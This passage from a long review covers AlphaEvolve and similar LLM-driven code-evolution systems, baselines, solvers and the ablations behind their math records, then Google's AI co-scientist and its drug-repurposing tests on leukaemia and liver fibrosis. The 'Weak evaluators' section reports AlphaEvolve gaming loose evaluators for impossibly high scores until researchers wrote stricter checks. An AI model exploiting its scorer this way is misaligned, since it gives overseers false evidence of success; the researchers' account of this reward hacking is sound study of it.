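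| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.510 | 1.505 | 1.503 by AlphaEvolve |
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.635 | Small gains by other researchers, then by AlphaEvolve |

The autocorrelation inequalities concern functions combined with shifted copies of themselves. AlphaEvolve's record of 0.8962 came from a quick experiment. After Boyer and Li beat it with gradient-based optimisation, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. Within a few hours it also switched to gradient-based methods, and it eventually reached 0.961. Such records partly depend on how long the search runs. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

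### Savings in Google's own systems

Google also used AlphaEvolve on problems where a small gain saves money every day. One was to decide which machine in a data centre should run a new job. A machine that runs out of memory while its processors are half idle wastes the rest of its capacity. Let *c* and *m* be the shares of a machine's free processor capacity and free memory that the job would use. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine the priority

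$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

The sum of the two fractions is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use both resources evenly. Google developed the rule in a simulator based on its past workloads, tested it on more recent ones and then introduced it in all its data centres. By Google's own measurements after the change, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

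AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a low-level program) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The new version was 23% faster on average than an expert-designed one and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google collected real inputs for the kernel, used half in the search and kept the rest for testing. AlphaEvolve replaced several months of human effort according to the white paper, but weeks according to the announcement.

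In a third case, AlphaEvolve made FlashAttention, a standard component of language models, 32% faster in one configuration. Its change to the chip circuit removed unnecessary bits, but Google's other design tools found the same improvement independently.

All these figures come from Google, and outsiders cannot check them. Davis found them impressive but saw too little detail to judge them. Their one advantage over the mathematical records is that Google had its own reason to measure the savings correctly before it changed every data centre.

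### The ablations

The white paper reports five ablations of AlphaEvolve.

| Version | What changed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | Every prompt contained the same starting program | Matrix multiplication, kissing numbers |
| No context in the prompt | The prompt had no explicit information about the problem | Matrix multiplication, kissing numbers |
| Small model only | One small model replaced the mixture of models | Matrix multiplication |
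| No full-file evolution | Only one part of the program, the loss function, could change | Matrix multiplication |
| No meta-prompt evolution | The models could not improve the instructions | Matrix multiplication |

The paper plots how each version's score rises as it uses more of its computing budget. Each curve is an average over several targets and three runs. The full system did better than every reduced version, and Google DeepMind concludes that each part makes a significant difference. The paper gives no table of final scores, so the sizes of the differences are hard to compare.

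Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve did better with a stronger model. A model's ability can make more difference when it has to edit hundreds of lines and use background information than when it completes a short function. The result without context suggests a human contribution, since people write much of that context. But none of the versions tested replaces the language model with random edits, as one of FunSearch's ablations did, so these experiments don't measure how far AlphaEvolve would get without a model.

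Georgiev and colleagues compared cheap and expensive models. On the first autocorrelation problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but cost 15 to 30 times less per token. The cheapest way to beat the published record was to run the cheap model many times, for a total of a few dollars. On a harder problem in finite geometry, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

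Using only expensive models sometimes gave worse results than mixing in cheaper ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker models add variety.

### The study of 67 problems

In June 2025 Davis complained that Google DeepMind had described only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set records and not the 37 or more others. He also asked how much human time, computing and trial and error the results had taken. The November study addresses some of these concerns. Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner, who had worked on AlphaEvolve at Google DeepMind, wrote it with Gómez-Serrano and Tao. They report on every problem they tried, even briefly, and say that preparing one usually took up to a few hours, but they do not give the total computing used for each.

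The 67 problems come from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and some already had known solutions. AlphaEvolve could usually handle only one side of a problem, because it can find a good example but cannot prove that no better one exists. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) mentions that AlphaEvolve found an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A full solution also needs a proof that fewer tiles are not enough.

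AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems and improved on it in several cases. For example, it packed 11 unit cubes into a cube with a side of 2.895, where the previous best was 2.912. It also helped the researchers correct a mistake. They thought they knew exactly which values satisfied an inequality about polynomials, but AlphaEvolve's examples did not fill the region they expected. The researchers had overlooked a consequence of the condition that the polynomial's roots add up to zero. They then conjectured two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, later proved.

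For a few problems, the team asked for a program that works at every size and scored each program on many sizes. One of these problems asks for the smallest Kakeya set, a set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a space with *p* points along each axis. In three dimensions, for primes *p* that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction that gives the upper bound

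$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18.$$

Two other Google systems completed the work. Deep Think derived the formula and a proof, and AlphaProof formalised the proof in Lean. The improvement is slight because the best earlier bound had the same two leading terms. The earlier paper did not focus on the smaller terms.

In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction was almost the same as a published one, although nobody had given AlphaEvolve the paper. Its models may have derived the construction independently or learned it in training. For some classical inequalities, the models seem more likely to have recognized the problem, because AlphaEvolve proposed the correct function within one or two rounds.

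Davis had not yet heard from experts whether such results were exciting, but two of them led to further mathematics. For Nikodym sets, close relatives of Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve produced a complicated construction that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The researchers simplified it by hand into a better one that improved on the best known bound. For another problem related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.612 to 1.668, and the shape of its examples inspired a general theorem. In both cases, the larger advance came from a person studying AlphaEvolve's constructions, and Tao wrote a paper on each.

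AlphaEvolve had limited or no success on some problems. It found no counterexample to well-known conjectures such as Sendov's, Crouzeix's and Sidorenko's, which may be true. On one problem about sums and differences, it reached about 1.21, below the 1.2715 that a known construction gives. On a problem about splitting factorials into large factors, it improved on a mathematician's program in 20 listed cases, but exact calculations later showed that its answer was the best possible in only ten of them.

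Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but had been missed because working out the right combination of standard ideas had not seemed worth the effort. They do not recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Weak evaluators

AlphaEvolve also found ways to get high scores without solving the problem. In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve had to propose a function, and the evaluator estimated integrals of that function numerically. It repeatedly proposed highly irregular functions for which the estimates were badly wrong, and received impossibly high scores. In other cases, the evaluator checked that a function was positive only at selected points, so the function could be negative between them.

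The researchers dealt with this by writing stricter evaluators. For example, they allowed only simple step functions or replaced fast approximate arithmetic with slower exact arithmetic. A search that tries thousands of programs is likely to find any weakness in an evaluator, so a person has to anticipate the weakness or notice when a score is implausibly high.

A correct score can be misleading when it comes from a limited range of numbers. In a problem about sums and products in finite arithmetic, AlphaEvolve found valid examples that seemed to beat a long-standing bound for primes around one billion. The researchers analysed the construction and concluded that the advantage came from the relatively small size of the numbers and would disappear as they grew, so the examples were not evidence of a better general bound.

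### Hints from experts

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it than when someone else did. On several problems, they compared results with and without a particular hint.

| Problem | Without the hint | Hint | With the hint | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sets of integers whose differences cover a long range (lower is better) | No better than 2.6571 | Code for a known construction, Singer difference sets | 2.6390 | Previous record: 2.6571 |
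| Long sequences of +1 and −1 whose sums along evenly spaced terms stay within 2 | 200 terms | Try sequences that are multiplicative or nearly so | 380 terms | Known maximum: 1,160 |
| Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality (higher is better) | 1.5 | Ideas from a published construction | 1.533 | Exact value: 1.5675 |
| Points that a Nikodym set can leave out of a plane of $q^2$ points (more is better) | About $q\log q$ | About $q^{3/2}$ is possible | About $q^{3/2}$ | Best known: about $q^{3/2}$ |

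Some hints contain much more of the solution than others. In the first row, people supplied the central mathematical idea as working code, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to use it. In the last row, they told it only how good a result was possible, and it found the constructions itself. People could give that hint only because they already knew the answer, which they would not for an open problem. In the second row, AlphaEvolve remained far from the known maximum even with good advice.

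AlphaEvolve has many settings, and these comparisons also support Davis's warning that nobody outside Google could tell how well it works without an experienced user. Georgiev and colleagues say they became better at prompting it with practice. They never went back to the problem on which AlphaEvolve had exploited the numerical integrals, but they expect they would now set it up differently.

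## What is lost when the language model or the search is replaced

Google DeepMind's ablations compare AlphaEvolve only with reduced versions of itself, and outsiders cannot repeat them because its code is not public. Other researchers have built open systems similar to AlphaEvolve and replaced the search or the language model. Some have worked on the same problems using conventional software without a language model.

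### Repeated sampling instead of evolution

*Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (2024) tested four search methods on four problems with nine language models, running each combination five times. It concluded that evolutionary search was important.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, came close to the opposite conclusion with newer models. They compared two simple baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Plain sampling sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Resampling works in rounds of 20 programs and adds three programs from the previous round to the prompt, with their scores. It picks those three at random from all the programs that ran, so it reuses earlier programs without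 favouring the better ones.

Every method used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, a budget of $20 per problem and a prompt with little mathematical advice. The models' training data ended in January 2025, before AlphaEvolve was announced, so they could not have memorised its results. Resampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and plain sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve was clearly ahead on the second autocorrelation inequality, scoring 0.8955 against 0.8795 for resampling. On the kissing number in 11 dimensions, resampling and plain sampling both found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, all far below the 592 that mathematicians had already found.

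Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so these scores cannot rank the methods reliably, but they make it unlikely that evolution brings a large general advantage at this budget. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, the company that developed ShinkaEvolve, so the finding does not come from a competitor. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs each, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

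The same study shows how a search can appear to succeed by luck. Several methods produced scaffolds for answering questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Each scaffold's score was based on only 90 answers, and each method kept its highest-scoring scaffold. On the following year's questions, the chosen scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10%, and all of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

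Results are more mixed at larger budgets. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods, each using 25,600 samples per problem from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The methods were plain sampling; OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve; and the paper's own system, TTT-Discover, which also trains the model on the problem during the search.

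| Problem | Plain sampling | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

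On the overlap problem, plain sampling beat both OpenEvolve and AlphaEvolve's result of 0.380924. OpenEvolve did better on the other three problems, even though its long prompts left so little room in the model's context that many answers were cut off.

### Smaller models and further training

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) needed only 150 programs to beat AlphaEvolve's first result for packing 26 circles into a square, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. It used several strong closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini.

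*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also beat AlphaEvolve's first packing, using a single open model with eight billion parameters. The system generates 512 programs at each step and stores up to 10,000, compared with OpenEvolve's default of 70. The larger budget may have made up for the weaker model, which would fit the formula for repeated sampling. The program it found produces its packing in 3 seconds, while ShinkaEvolve's takes about 75.

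These comparisons, like the one between *CodeEvolve* and AlphaEvolve's published scores, change the model, the prompt and the budget together. Yuksekgonul and colleagues came closer to replacing only the model when they ran TTT-Discover with the same number of samples on the small Qwen3-8B and the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The larger model did better on all three mathematical problems in the table above. On the overlap problem, where lower is better, Qwen3-8B reached 0.380932, slightly worse than the human record of 0.380927, while gpt-oss-120b set a new record. On the second autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better, Qwen3-8B scored 0.9472 and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.9591, both below AlphaEvolve's 0.961.

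ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover can also train the model on its own attempts, rewarding programs that score well. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that a typical run costs about $500. They measured the effects of training and search separately, using a kernel for an operation in AlphaFold. The table gives the best kernel's running time in microseconds. "Reuse" means that the model starts from earlier solutions instead of from scratch each time.

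| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Without reuse | 5,352 | 5,274 |
| With reuse | 2,061 | 1,203 |

The best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds. Training alone saved less than 2%, but once the model could build on earlier solutions, training cut the time by a further 42%. The effects of training and of building on earlier solutions are not additive, as with the model and the evaluator in the one-in-a-million example.

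Reuse probably matters more here than in the mathematical problems because the kernel is the answer, whereas a program for the overlap problem searches for an answer for up to ten minutes.

Training a general-purpose model on 25,600 attempts at one problem also makes it less general. Wang and colleagues found that some of the benefit of training on one problem carried over to others, where the model also made faster progress.

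### Solvers without a language model

Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, removed the language model altogether. They wrote three kinds of geometry problem from AlphaEvolve's set as formulas and gave them to two general-purpose solvers, the commercial FICO Xpress and the open-source SCIP. For *n* circles in a square with sides of length 1, the unknowns are each circle's centre $(x_i,y_i)$ and radius $r_i$. The solver has to maximise the sum of the radii while meeting the conditions

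$$r_i\le x_i\le 1-r_i,\qquad r_i\le y_i\le 1-r_i,\qquad d_{ij}\ge r_i+r_j.$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of circles *i* and *j*. The first two conditions keep each circle inside the square and the third stops any two from overlapping. With 26 circles there are 78 unknowns and 325 pairs to keep apart.

The solver divides the possible values of the unknowns into regions. For each region, it calculates a limit that no packing there can exceed and discards the region if that limit is below the best packing found so far. If it discards every region, it has proved that its packing is the best possible, which AlphaEvolve's search cannot do.

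The solvers did not get that far with circles. The best simple limit comes from the circles' total area, which is at most 1, so the sum of their radii is at most $\sqrt{n/\pi}$. For 26 circles that limit is 2.877, about 9% above the sum for the best known packing. But the solvers' packings were very good, as were their results on the other two kinds of problem.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve's first result | Solver |
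|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 32 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.93794 | 2.93957 |
| 16 points in a plane: squared ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower is better) | 12.88927 | 12.88924 |
| The same ratio for 14 points in space (lower is better) | 4.16585 | 4.16578 |
| Side of a hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons (lower is better) | 3.93010 | 3.92485 |
| The same for 12 unit hexagons (lower is better) | 3.94192 | 3.94165 |

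AlphaEvolve later matched the solver's result for 32 circles. For the 16 points, plain sampling from Gemini also found the solver's arrangement to within rounding, so reaching that record required neither evolutionary search nor a sophisticated solver.

Berthold and colleagues write that such problems take "seconds or minutes". In their longer study, *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026), typical runs had a limit of 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, after up to 5,000 seconds of local searches from random starting points. For circles in a square, the main run took an average of 3.1 seconds to come within 1% of the best known result, not counting those local searches. For polygons it took about 18 minutes. But AlphaEvolve's first improvement on the 26-circle record was less than 0.1%, so the time to come within 1% is a poor guide to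 how long it takes to set a record.

The longer study also reports a new record for packing 11 cubes into a larger cube. The solver's container is 2.89445 times as wide as each small cube, and Berthold and colleagues compare this with a 1998 result of 2.9121. They do not mention that AlphaEvolve had already reached 2.895, which is practically the same.

All the researchers in these two studies work for FICO or institutions in Berlin, and three belong to the institute that develops SCIP, so they have an interest in showing that solvers do well. That interest matters little for the packings, which anyone can check, but more for the claim that solvers are easy to use. They also chose the problems because AlphaEvolve had drawn attention to them. The solvers could have set these records without a language model, but nobody had used them to do it.

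### One problem, many methods

Most of these groups tried the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. *The practical test*, a trade-fair article from Valve World Expo, gives the solver's score as 2.63591551. It puts the solver's margin over AlphaEvolve at 0.002%, which matches the 26-circle problem.

| Method | Language model | Effort | Total radius | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record before AlphaEvolve | None | Not stated | 2.634 | Wang and colleagues |
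| AlphaEvolve, first result | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Not published | 2.63586 | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
| AlphaEvolve, later result | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Not published | 2.63598 | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
| ShinkaEvolve, with expert hints | Several closed models | 150 programs, about $12 | 2.63598 | Wang and colleagues |
| ShinkaEvolve, with few hints | Gemini 2.5 | $20 | 2.63598 | Gideoni and colleagues |
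| Resampling | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $20 | 2.63590 | Gideoni and colleagues |
| Plain sampling | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $20 | 2.632 | Gideoni and colleagues |
| Plain sampling, with code for the best radii | Not stated | 1,000 programs | 2.63598 | Gideoni and colleagues |
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | 300 rounds | 2.541 | Gideoni and colleagues |
| ThetaEvolve | Open model, 8 billion parameters | 512 programs per step | 2.63598 | Wang and colleagues |
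| TTT-Discover | Qwen3-8B, trained on the problem | 25,600 programs | 2.63598 | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
| Solver | None | Not stated | 2.63592 | Valve World Expo |

Many methods stop at 2.63598, so it may be the maximum, though nobody has proved it. A problem like this cannot distinguish between the best systems, even with more decimal places. ThetaEvolve's evaluator, for example, accepts overlaps of up to one millionth. Shrinking all 26 radii by that amount removes any overlap but lowers the score to about 2.63596, which still beats AlphaEvolve's first result. This correction is larger than any difference between the top systems.

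Here, plain sampling on a $20 budget did not reach even the record that people had set before AlphaEvolve. But it matched the best systems when its prompt included a short function written by people.

### What people fix in advance

That function calculates the best radii for any set of centres. Once the centres are fixed, so are the distances between them, and choosing the radii becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The model then has to find good values for only the 52 coordinates of the centres, instead of all 78 numbers. *ExpEvolve* (2026) includes a version of the problem with this step built in, so programs propose only the centres.

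Advice in the prompt can matter as much. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for this problem gives the best known score, suggests where to put large and small circles, and names a suitable optimisation routine. ShinkaEvolve found the best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. These are few runs, but they suggest that some of ShinkaEvolve's efficiency came from the people who wrote the prompt. The same advice made both baselines worse, lowering the score of plain sampling to 2.626 and of resampling to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the advice was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

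The clearest evidence comes from the problem about sign changes in a function and its Fourier transform, where AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. AlphaEvolve searched only among functions built from four polynomials, a choice taken from an earlier mathematical paper. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines also reached 0.3521 with this formulation. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods improved to 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's, but still well above the older record of 0.32831.

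Narrowing the choice had the opposite effect. When the researchers limited every circle's radius to 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514. In these experiments, the formulation determined the best possible result, and each method reached it.

### Does a general model need less preparation?

Someone has to formulate the problem for a solver, but for circles a general-purpose model saves little of that work. The solver needs only the three conditions above, which AlphaEvolve's evaluator has to check anyway. To go from a square to a rectangle with the same perimeter, the user only has to add one unknown for the width.

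The reply is stronger for more complicated shapes, because the formulas took expertise to write even though the solvers were off the shelf. A program can easily check whether two hexagons overlap, but a solver needs that condition as a set of equations and inequalities. Berthold and colleagues derived theirs from a theorem about when such systems have no solution, and say that the derivation should be accessible to anyone with a graduate education in optimisation. They also added a condition on the distance between polygons' centres that was logically unnecessary but helped the solver. In a shorter test, the solver found a packing for 734 of 750 polygon problems with this condition and 416 without it.

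Solvers are a poor fit for some problems. In the kissing problem, a direct formulation for 593 spheres in 11 dimensions has 6,523 coordinates and more than 175,000 pairs of spheres to keep apart, and Berthold and colleagues name this problem as one where the growing size of the formulation is an obstacle. The speed of a GPU kernel has no convenient formula, but a computer can measure it. A language model with an evaluator can work on anything that a program can score, which is its advantage over a solver.

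The two approaches also overlap. In the open systems, the language models often wrote programs that use classical optimisation solvers or algorithms, although an article from INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, describes AlphaEvolve as finding improvements without them. The best circle-packing programs from ShinkaEvolve and TTT-Discover both use sequential least squares programming, a standard method that adjusts all the positions and radii together, as does OpenEvolve's published program for 26 circles. As in AlphaEvolve, the language models designed the search and older software did most of the numerical work.

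*HeurEvo* (2026) deliberately combines the approaches by evolving programs that can call solvers. It covers 14 versions of the geometry problems from the solver study. Its developers still wrote the problem descriptions and mathematical formulations by hand and ran a separate search for each problem size.

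## Biological hypotheses from AI co-scientist and their laboratory tests

AlphaEvolve and similar open systems depend on a program that scores every candidate automatically, but nobody can write such a program for most biological hypotheses. To find out whether a cancer drug also prevents liver scarring, someone has to grow cells, treat them and measure the result, and a full answer requires trials in patients. Google introduced AI co-scientist in a February 2025 preprint and published it in *Nature* in May 2026. Like AlphaEvolve, the system repeatedly proposes, compares and varies candidates, but language models do the comparing. People then choose a few of the highest-ranked ideas and test them.

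### From a research goal to a ranked list

A scientist gives AI co-scientist a research goal in ordinary language and can add constraints, background papers or earlier results. The system returns a ranked list of hypotheses, with reasons and suggested experiments. It runs on Gemini 2.0, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the *Nature* paper. AlphaEvolve initially used the same generation of models.

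A supervisor agent breaks the goal into tasks for six other agents, which can work in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes each agent's role, and most of the agents have a rough counterpart in AlphaEvolve.

| Agent | Task | Rough counterpart in AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Proposes hypotheses based on literature and data | The model that writes new programs |
| Reflection | Reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty | Optional grading by a language model |
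| Ranking | Compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate | The evaluator's score |
| Proximity | Groups similar hypotheses to keep the list varied | Islands and MAP-Elites |
| Evolution | Refines and combines the highest-ranked hypotheses | Edits to earlier programs |
| Meta-review | Draws lessons from the debates and writes the final proposal | Evolving the instructions in the prompt |

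These agents, which Google calls specialised, are all based on the general-purpose Gemini model and differ in the tasks they perform. They can search the web and query ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, and UniProt, a database of proteins. Google DeepMind is also testing a version that can use AlphaFold. Most of the system's computing goes into checking hypotheses against literature and data, so it draws on other scientists' published work directly as well as through the model's training.

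### The Elo tournament

The ranking agent uses Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. If hypothesis A has rating $R_A$ and hypothesis B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so without draws the expected score is the probability of winning. A hypothesis rated 1600 has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-1})$, or about 0.91, against one rated 1200. After the comparison, A's rating changes to

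$$R_A'=R_A+K(S_A-E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is the actual result and *K* sets the size of the change. With *K* = 32, a common value in chess, the favourite gains about 3 points for winning and loses about 29 for an upset. The other hypothesis gains or loses the same number.

Google's AI co-scientist gives each new hypothesis an Elo rating of 1200. It compares pairs of high-ranked hypotheses through a debate of several turns and lower-ranked pairs through a single quick comparison, so it uses less computing on ideas that are unlikely to reach the final list.

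Google DeepMind compares the tournament to its game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaStar. The rules of Go determine who has won, but in this tournament a language model picks the winner, so a high rating means only that the model picked the hypothesis over its competitors. Because the formula depends only on differences between ratings, a tournament between 30 false hypotheses would still produce a winner, possibly with a high rating.

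Google tested whether AI co-scientist's ratings track correctness on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. The system generated several answers to each question and rated them. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and choosing the highest-rated answer to each question gave an accuracy of 78.4%. This is evidence that the ratings contain some information about correctness on exam questions, whose answers the model may be able to work out. It is weaker evidence about hypotheses for untested drugs, which depend on facts that nobody has yet measured.

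Google also asked experts to assess the results for 11 open research goals. The experts gave the hypotheses average scores of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. These scores measure how promising the ideas looked to people who did not know the answers, and only the laboratory tests could show whether the ideas were right.

### Drugs for leukaemia

The first laboratory test concerned acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Google asked AI co-scientist for existing drugs that might treat it. Experts chose five of the 30 highest-ranked proposals for testing, and three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

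The three were binimetinib, a melanoma drug; pacritinib, a drug for a bone marrow disease; and cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug whose manufacturer withdrew it in 2001 because of severe muscle damage. The researchers treated cells with a range of doses of each drug and estimated its IC50, the concentration that halves the measured response, which is lower for more potent drugs. Binimetinib's IC50 was only 7 nanomolar in the most sensitive cell line, and Google reported activity at concentrations that doctors could use in patients.

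However, using these drugs against AML was not new. Doctors had already given binimetinib to AML patients in a small trial published in 2019. Pacritinib, which blocks FLT3, a protein often mutated in AML, had also reached trials in AML patients. The link was less direct for cerivastatin, but doctors had tried another statin with chemotherapy. The laboratory results therefore show that AI co-scientist and the experts could pick plausible drugs from existing research, but they are weak evidence that the system can find a connection that specialists have missed.

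Google then looked for candidates without earlier laboratory evidence in AML. One of them, KIRA6, blocks a protein involved in the cell's response to stress. It inhibited three AML cell lines, KG-1, MOLM-13 and HL-60. KG-1 was the most sensitive, with an IC50 of 13 nanomolar. This result is more original than the first three, but KIRA6 is an experimental compound, not an approved drug, so it would need far more safety testing.

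The *Nature* version adds drug combinations, which also showed potential benefits in cell lines. Combinations are a harder test of the system than single drugs because there are many more of them (100 drugs form 4,950 pairs) and researchers are less likely to have studied any particular pair. As Nature Asia notes, all these candidates would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, and some of them harm healthy cells just as much.

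### Drugs for liver fibrosis

The liver test has a more detailed published account and includes a comparison with a human expert. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked AI co-scientist for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes in liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue after long-term damage. Epigenomic changes alter how a cell uses its genes without altering the DNA sequence. According to PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, the researchers used a single prompt.

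The system suggested testing drugs that inhibit three kinds of protein: histone deacetylases (HDACs), which make DNA pack more tightly; DNMT1, which copies chemical marks on DNA when cells divide; and BRD4, which helps switch genes on. For comparison, the Stanford geneticist Gary Peltz reviewed the literature and chose two other epigenomic targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

The team tested the drugs on organoids, tiny clumps of laboratory-grown cells containing several types of liver cell. They grew the organoids from human stem cells engineered to glow when they produce collagen, the main protein in scar tissue. On day 13 they added TGFβ, a signalling protein that causes scarring, alone or with a drug. They then measured the glow and counted the cells to check whether the drug was toxic. The controls were untreated organoids, organoids given TGFβ alone, and three drugs the team already knew to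 work.

TGFβ changed how some genes were packaged, and the last column of the table shows how much each drug reduced the number of these genes. Guan and colleagues measured this only for the drugs that reduced scarring.

| Target | Drug and dose | Chosen by | Reduced scarring? | Reduction in packaging changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGFβ receptor | SB431542, 10 µM | Known from earlier work | Yes | 100% |
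| p38 | SB202190, 10 µM | Known from earlier work | Yes | 94% |
| GSK3β | CHIR-99021, 3 µM | Known from earlier work | Yes | 84% |
| HDACs | Vorinostat, 1 µM | AI co-scientist | Yes | 91% |
| BRD4 | ZEN-3694 and I-BET762, 2 µM; JQ1, 1 µM | AI co-scientist | Yes, all three | 43% |
| DNMT1 | GSK3685032 | AI co-scientist | No, and toxic | – |
| EZH2 | GSK126 | Peltz | No | – |
| SMARCA2/4 | PFI-3 | Peltz | No | – |

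Two of the system's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's did. This is a success for the system, but the sample is very small. If two of five targets work, three picked at random will include both of them 30% of the time. One expert's two choices are also weak evidence of what other specialists would have chosen.

Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) highlights that the system's suggestions pointed towards drugs that reshape gene activity rather than ones that target a single scarring pathway. But the researchers had already chosen that direction by asking about epigenomic changes. The system chose three targets within it and proposed ways to test them. For example, it recommended sequencing RNA from single cells and mapping which parts of the DNA were accessible. Both methods are standard, but combining them into a plan would have taken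 a person some effort. The team followed the sequencing recommendation with more than 600,000 cells.

Google DeepMind also says that vorinostat blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. That figure refers to changes in gene packaging, not the amount of scar tissue. TGFβ changed the packaging near 636 genes, and vorinostat reduced that number by 91%. Two of the three known drugs reduced it more, but one of them blocks the TGFβ receptor itself, so it would be expected to prevent most of TGFβ's effects.

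Organoids treated with the drugs that worked also had more functional liver cells than organoids given TGFβ alone. Guan and colleagues describe this increase as regeneration. For the BRD4 inhibitors, the increase was statistically significant in stained tissue but not when the team counted the cells individually.

Unlike a patient's liver, the organoids have no immune cells, which play a large part in many liver diseases. The team added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, so the experiment shows that the drugs can prevent new scarring, not that they can remove existing scars. Patients usually need treatment after scarring has begun.

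### What was already known about the liver drugs

Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, although they cite a little supporting evidence from cells and rodents. Their claim seems too strong. In 2015, *Suberoylanilide hydroxamic acid suppresses hepatic stellate cells activation*, whose title uses another name for vorinostat, reported that the drug strongly suppressed the activation of human stellate cells, which produce much of the liver's scar tissue. That finding came from a search for safe and effective drugs against fibrosis.

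BRD4 was not a new target either. In 2015 Ning Ding and colleagues reported that JQ1, one of the three BRD4 inhibitors in the table, reduced liver fibrosis in mice. The system had access to the scientific literature, so the simplest explanation is that it found and combined existing evidence. This can still be valuable. Google DeepMind says that only a handful of papers had linked one of the two successful drugs to liver fibrosis, and an expert could easily overlook those among thousands.

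Earlier work also supported Peltz's choices. EZH2 inhibitors had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models, but GSK126, an EZH2 inhibitor, had no effect in the organoids. Since results in mice and organoids can disagree, a drug that works in organoids may not work in an animal. A clinical trial would be needed to find out which better predicts the effect in patients.

Of the 21 people who wrote the liver paper, 12 declared that they worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Stanford researchers, who carried out the experiments, declared no competing interests.

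### How bacterial DNA crosses between species

In the third test, AI co-scientist tried to answer a question that a research team had already answered in unpublished work. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, study pieces of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands). These spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

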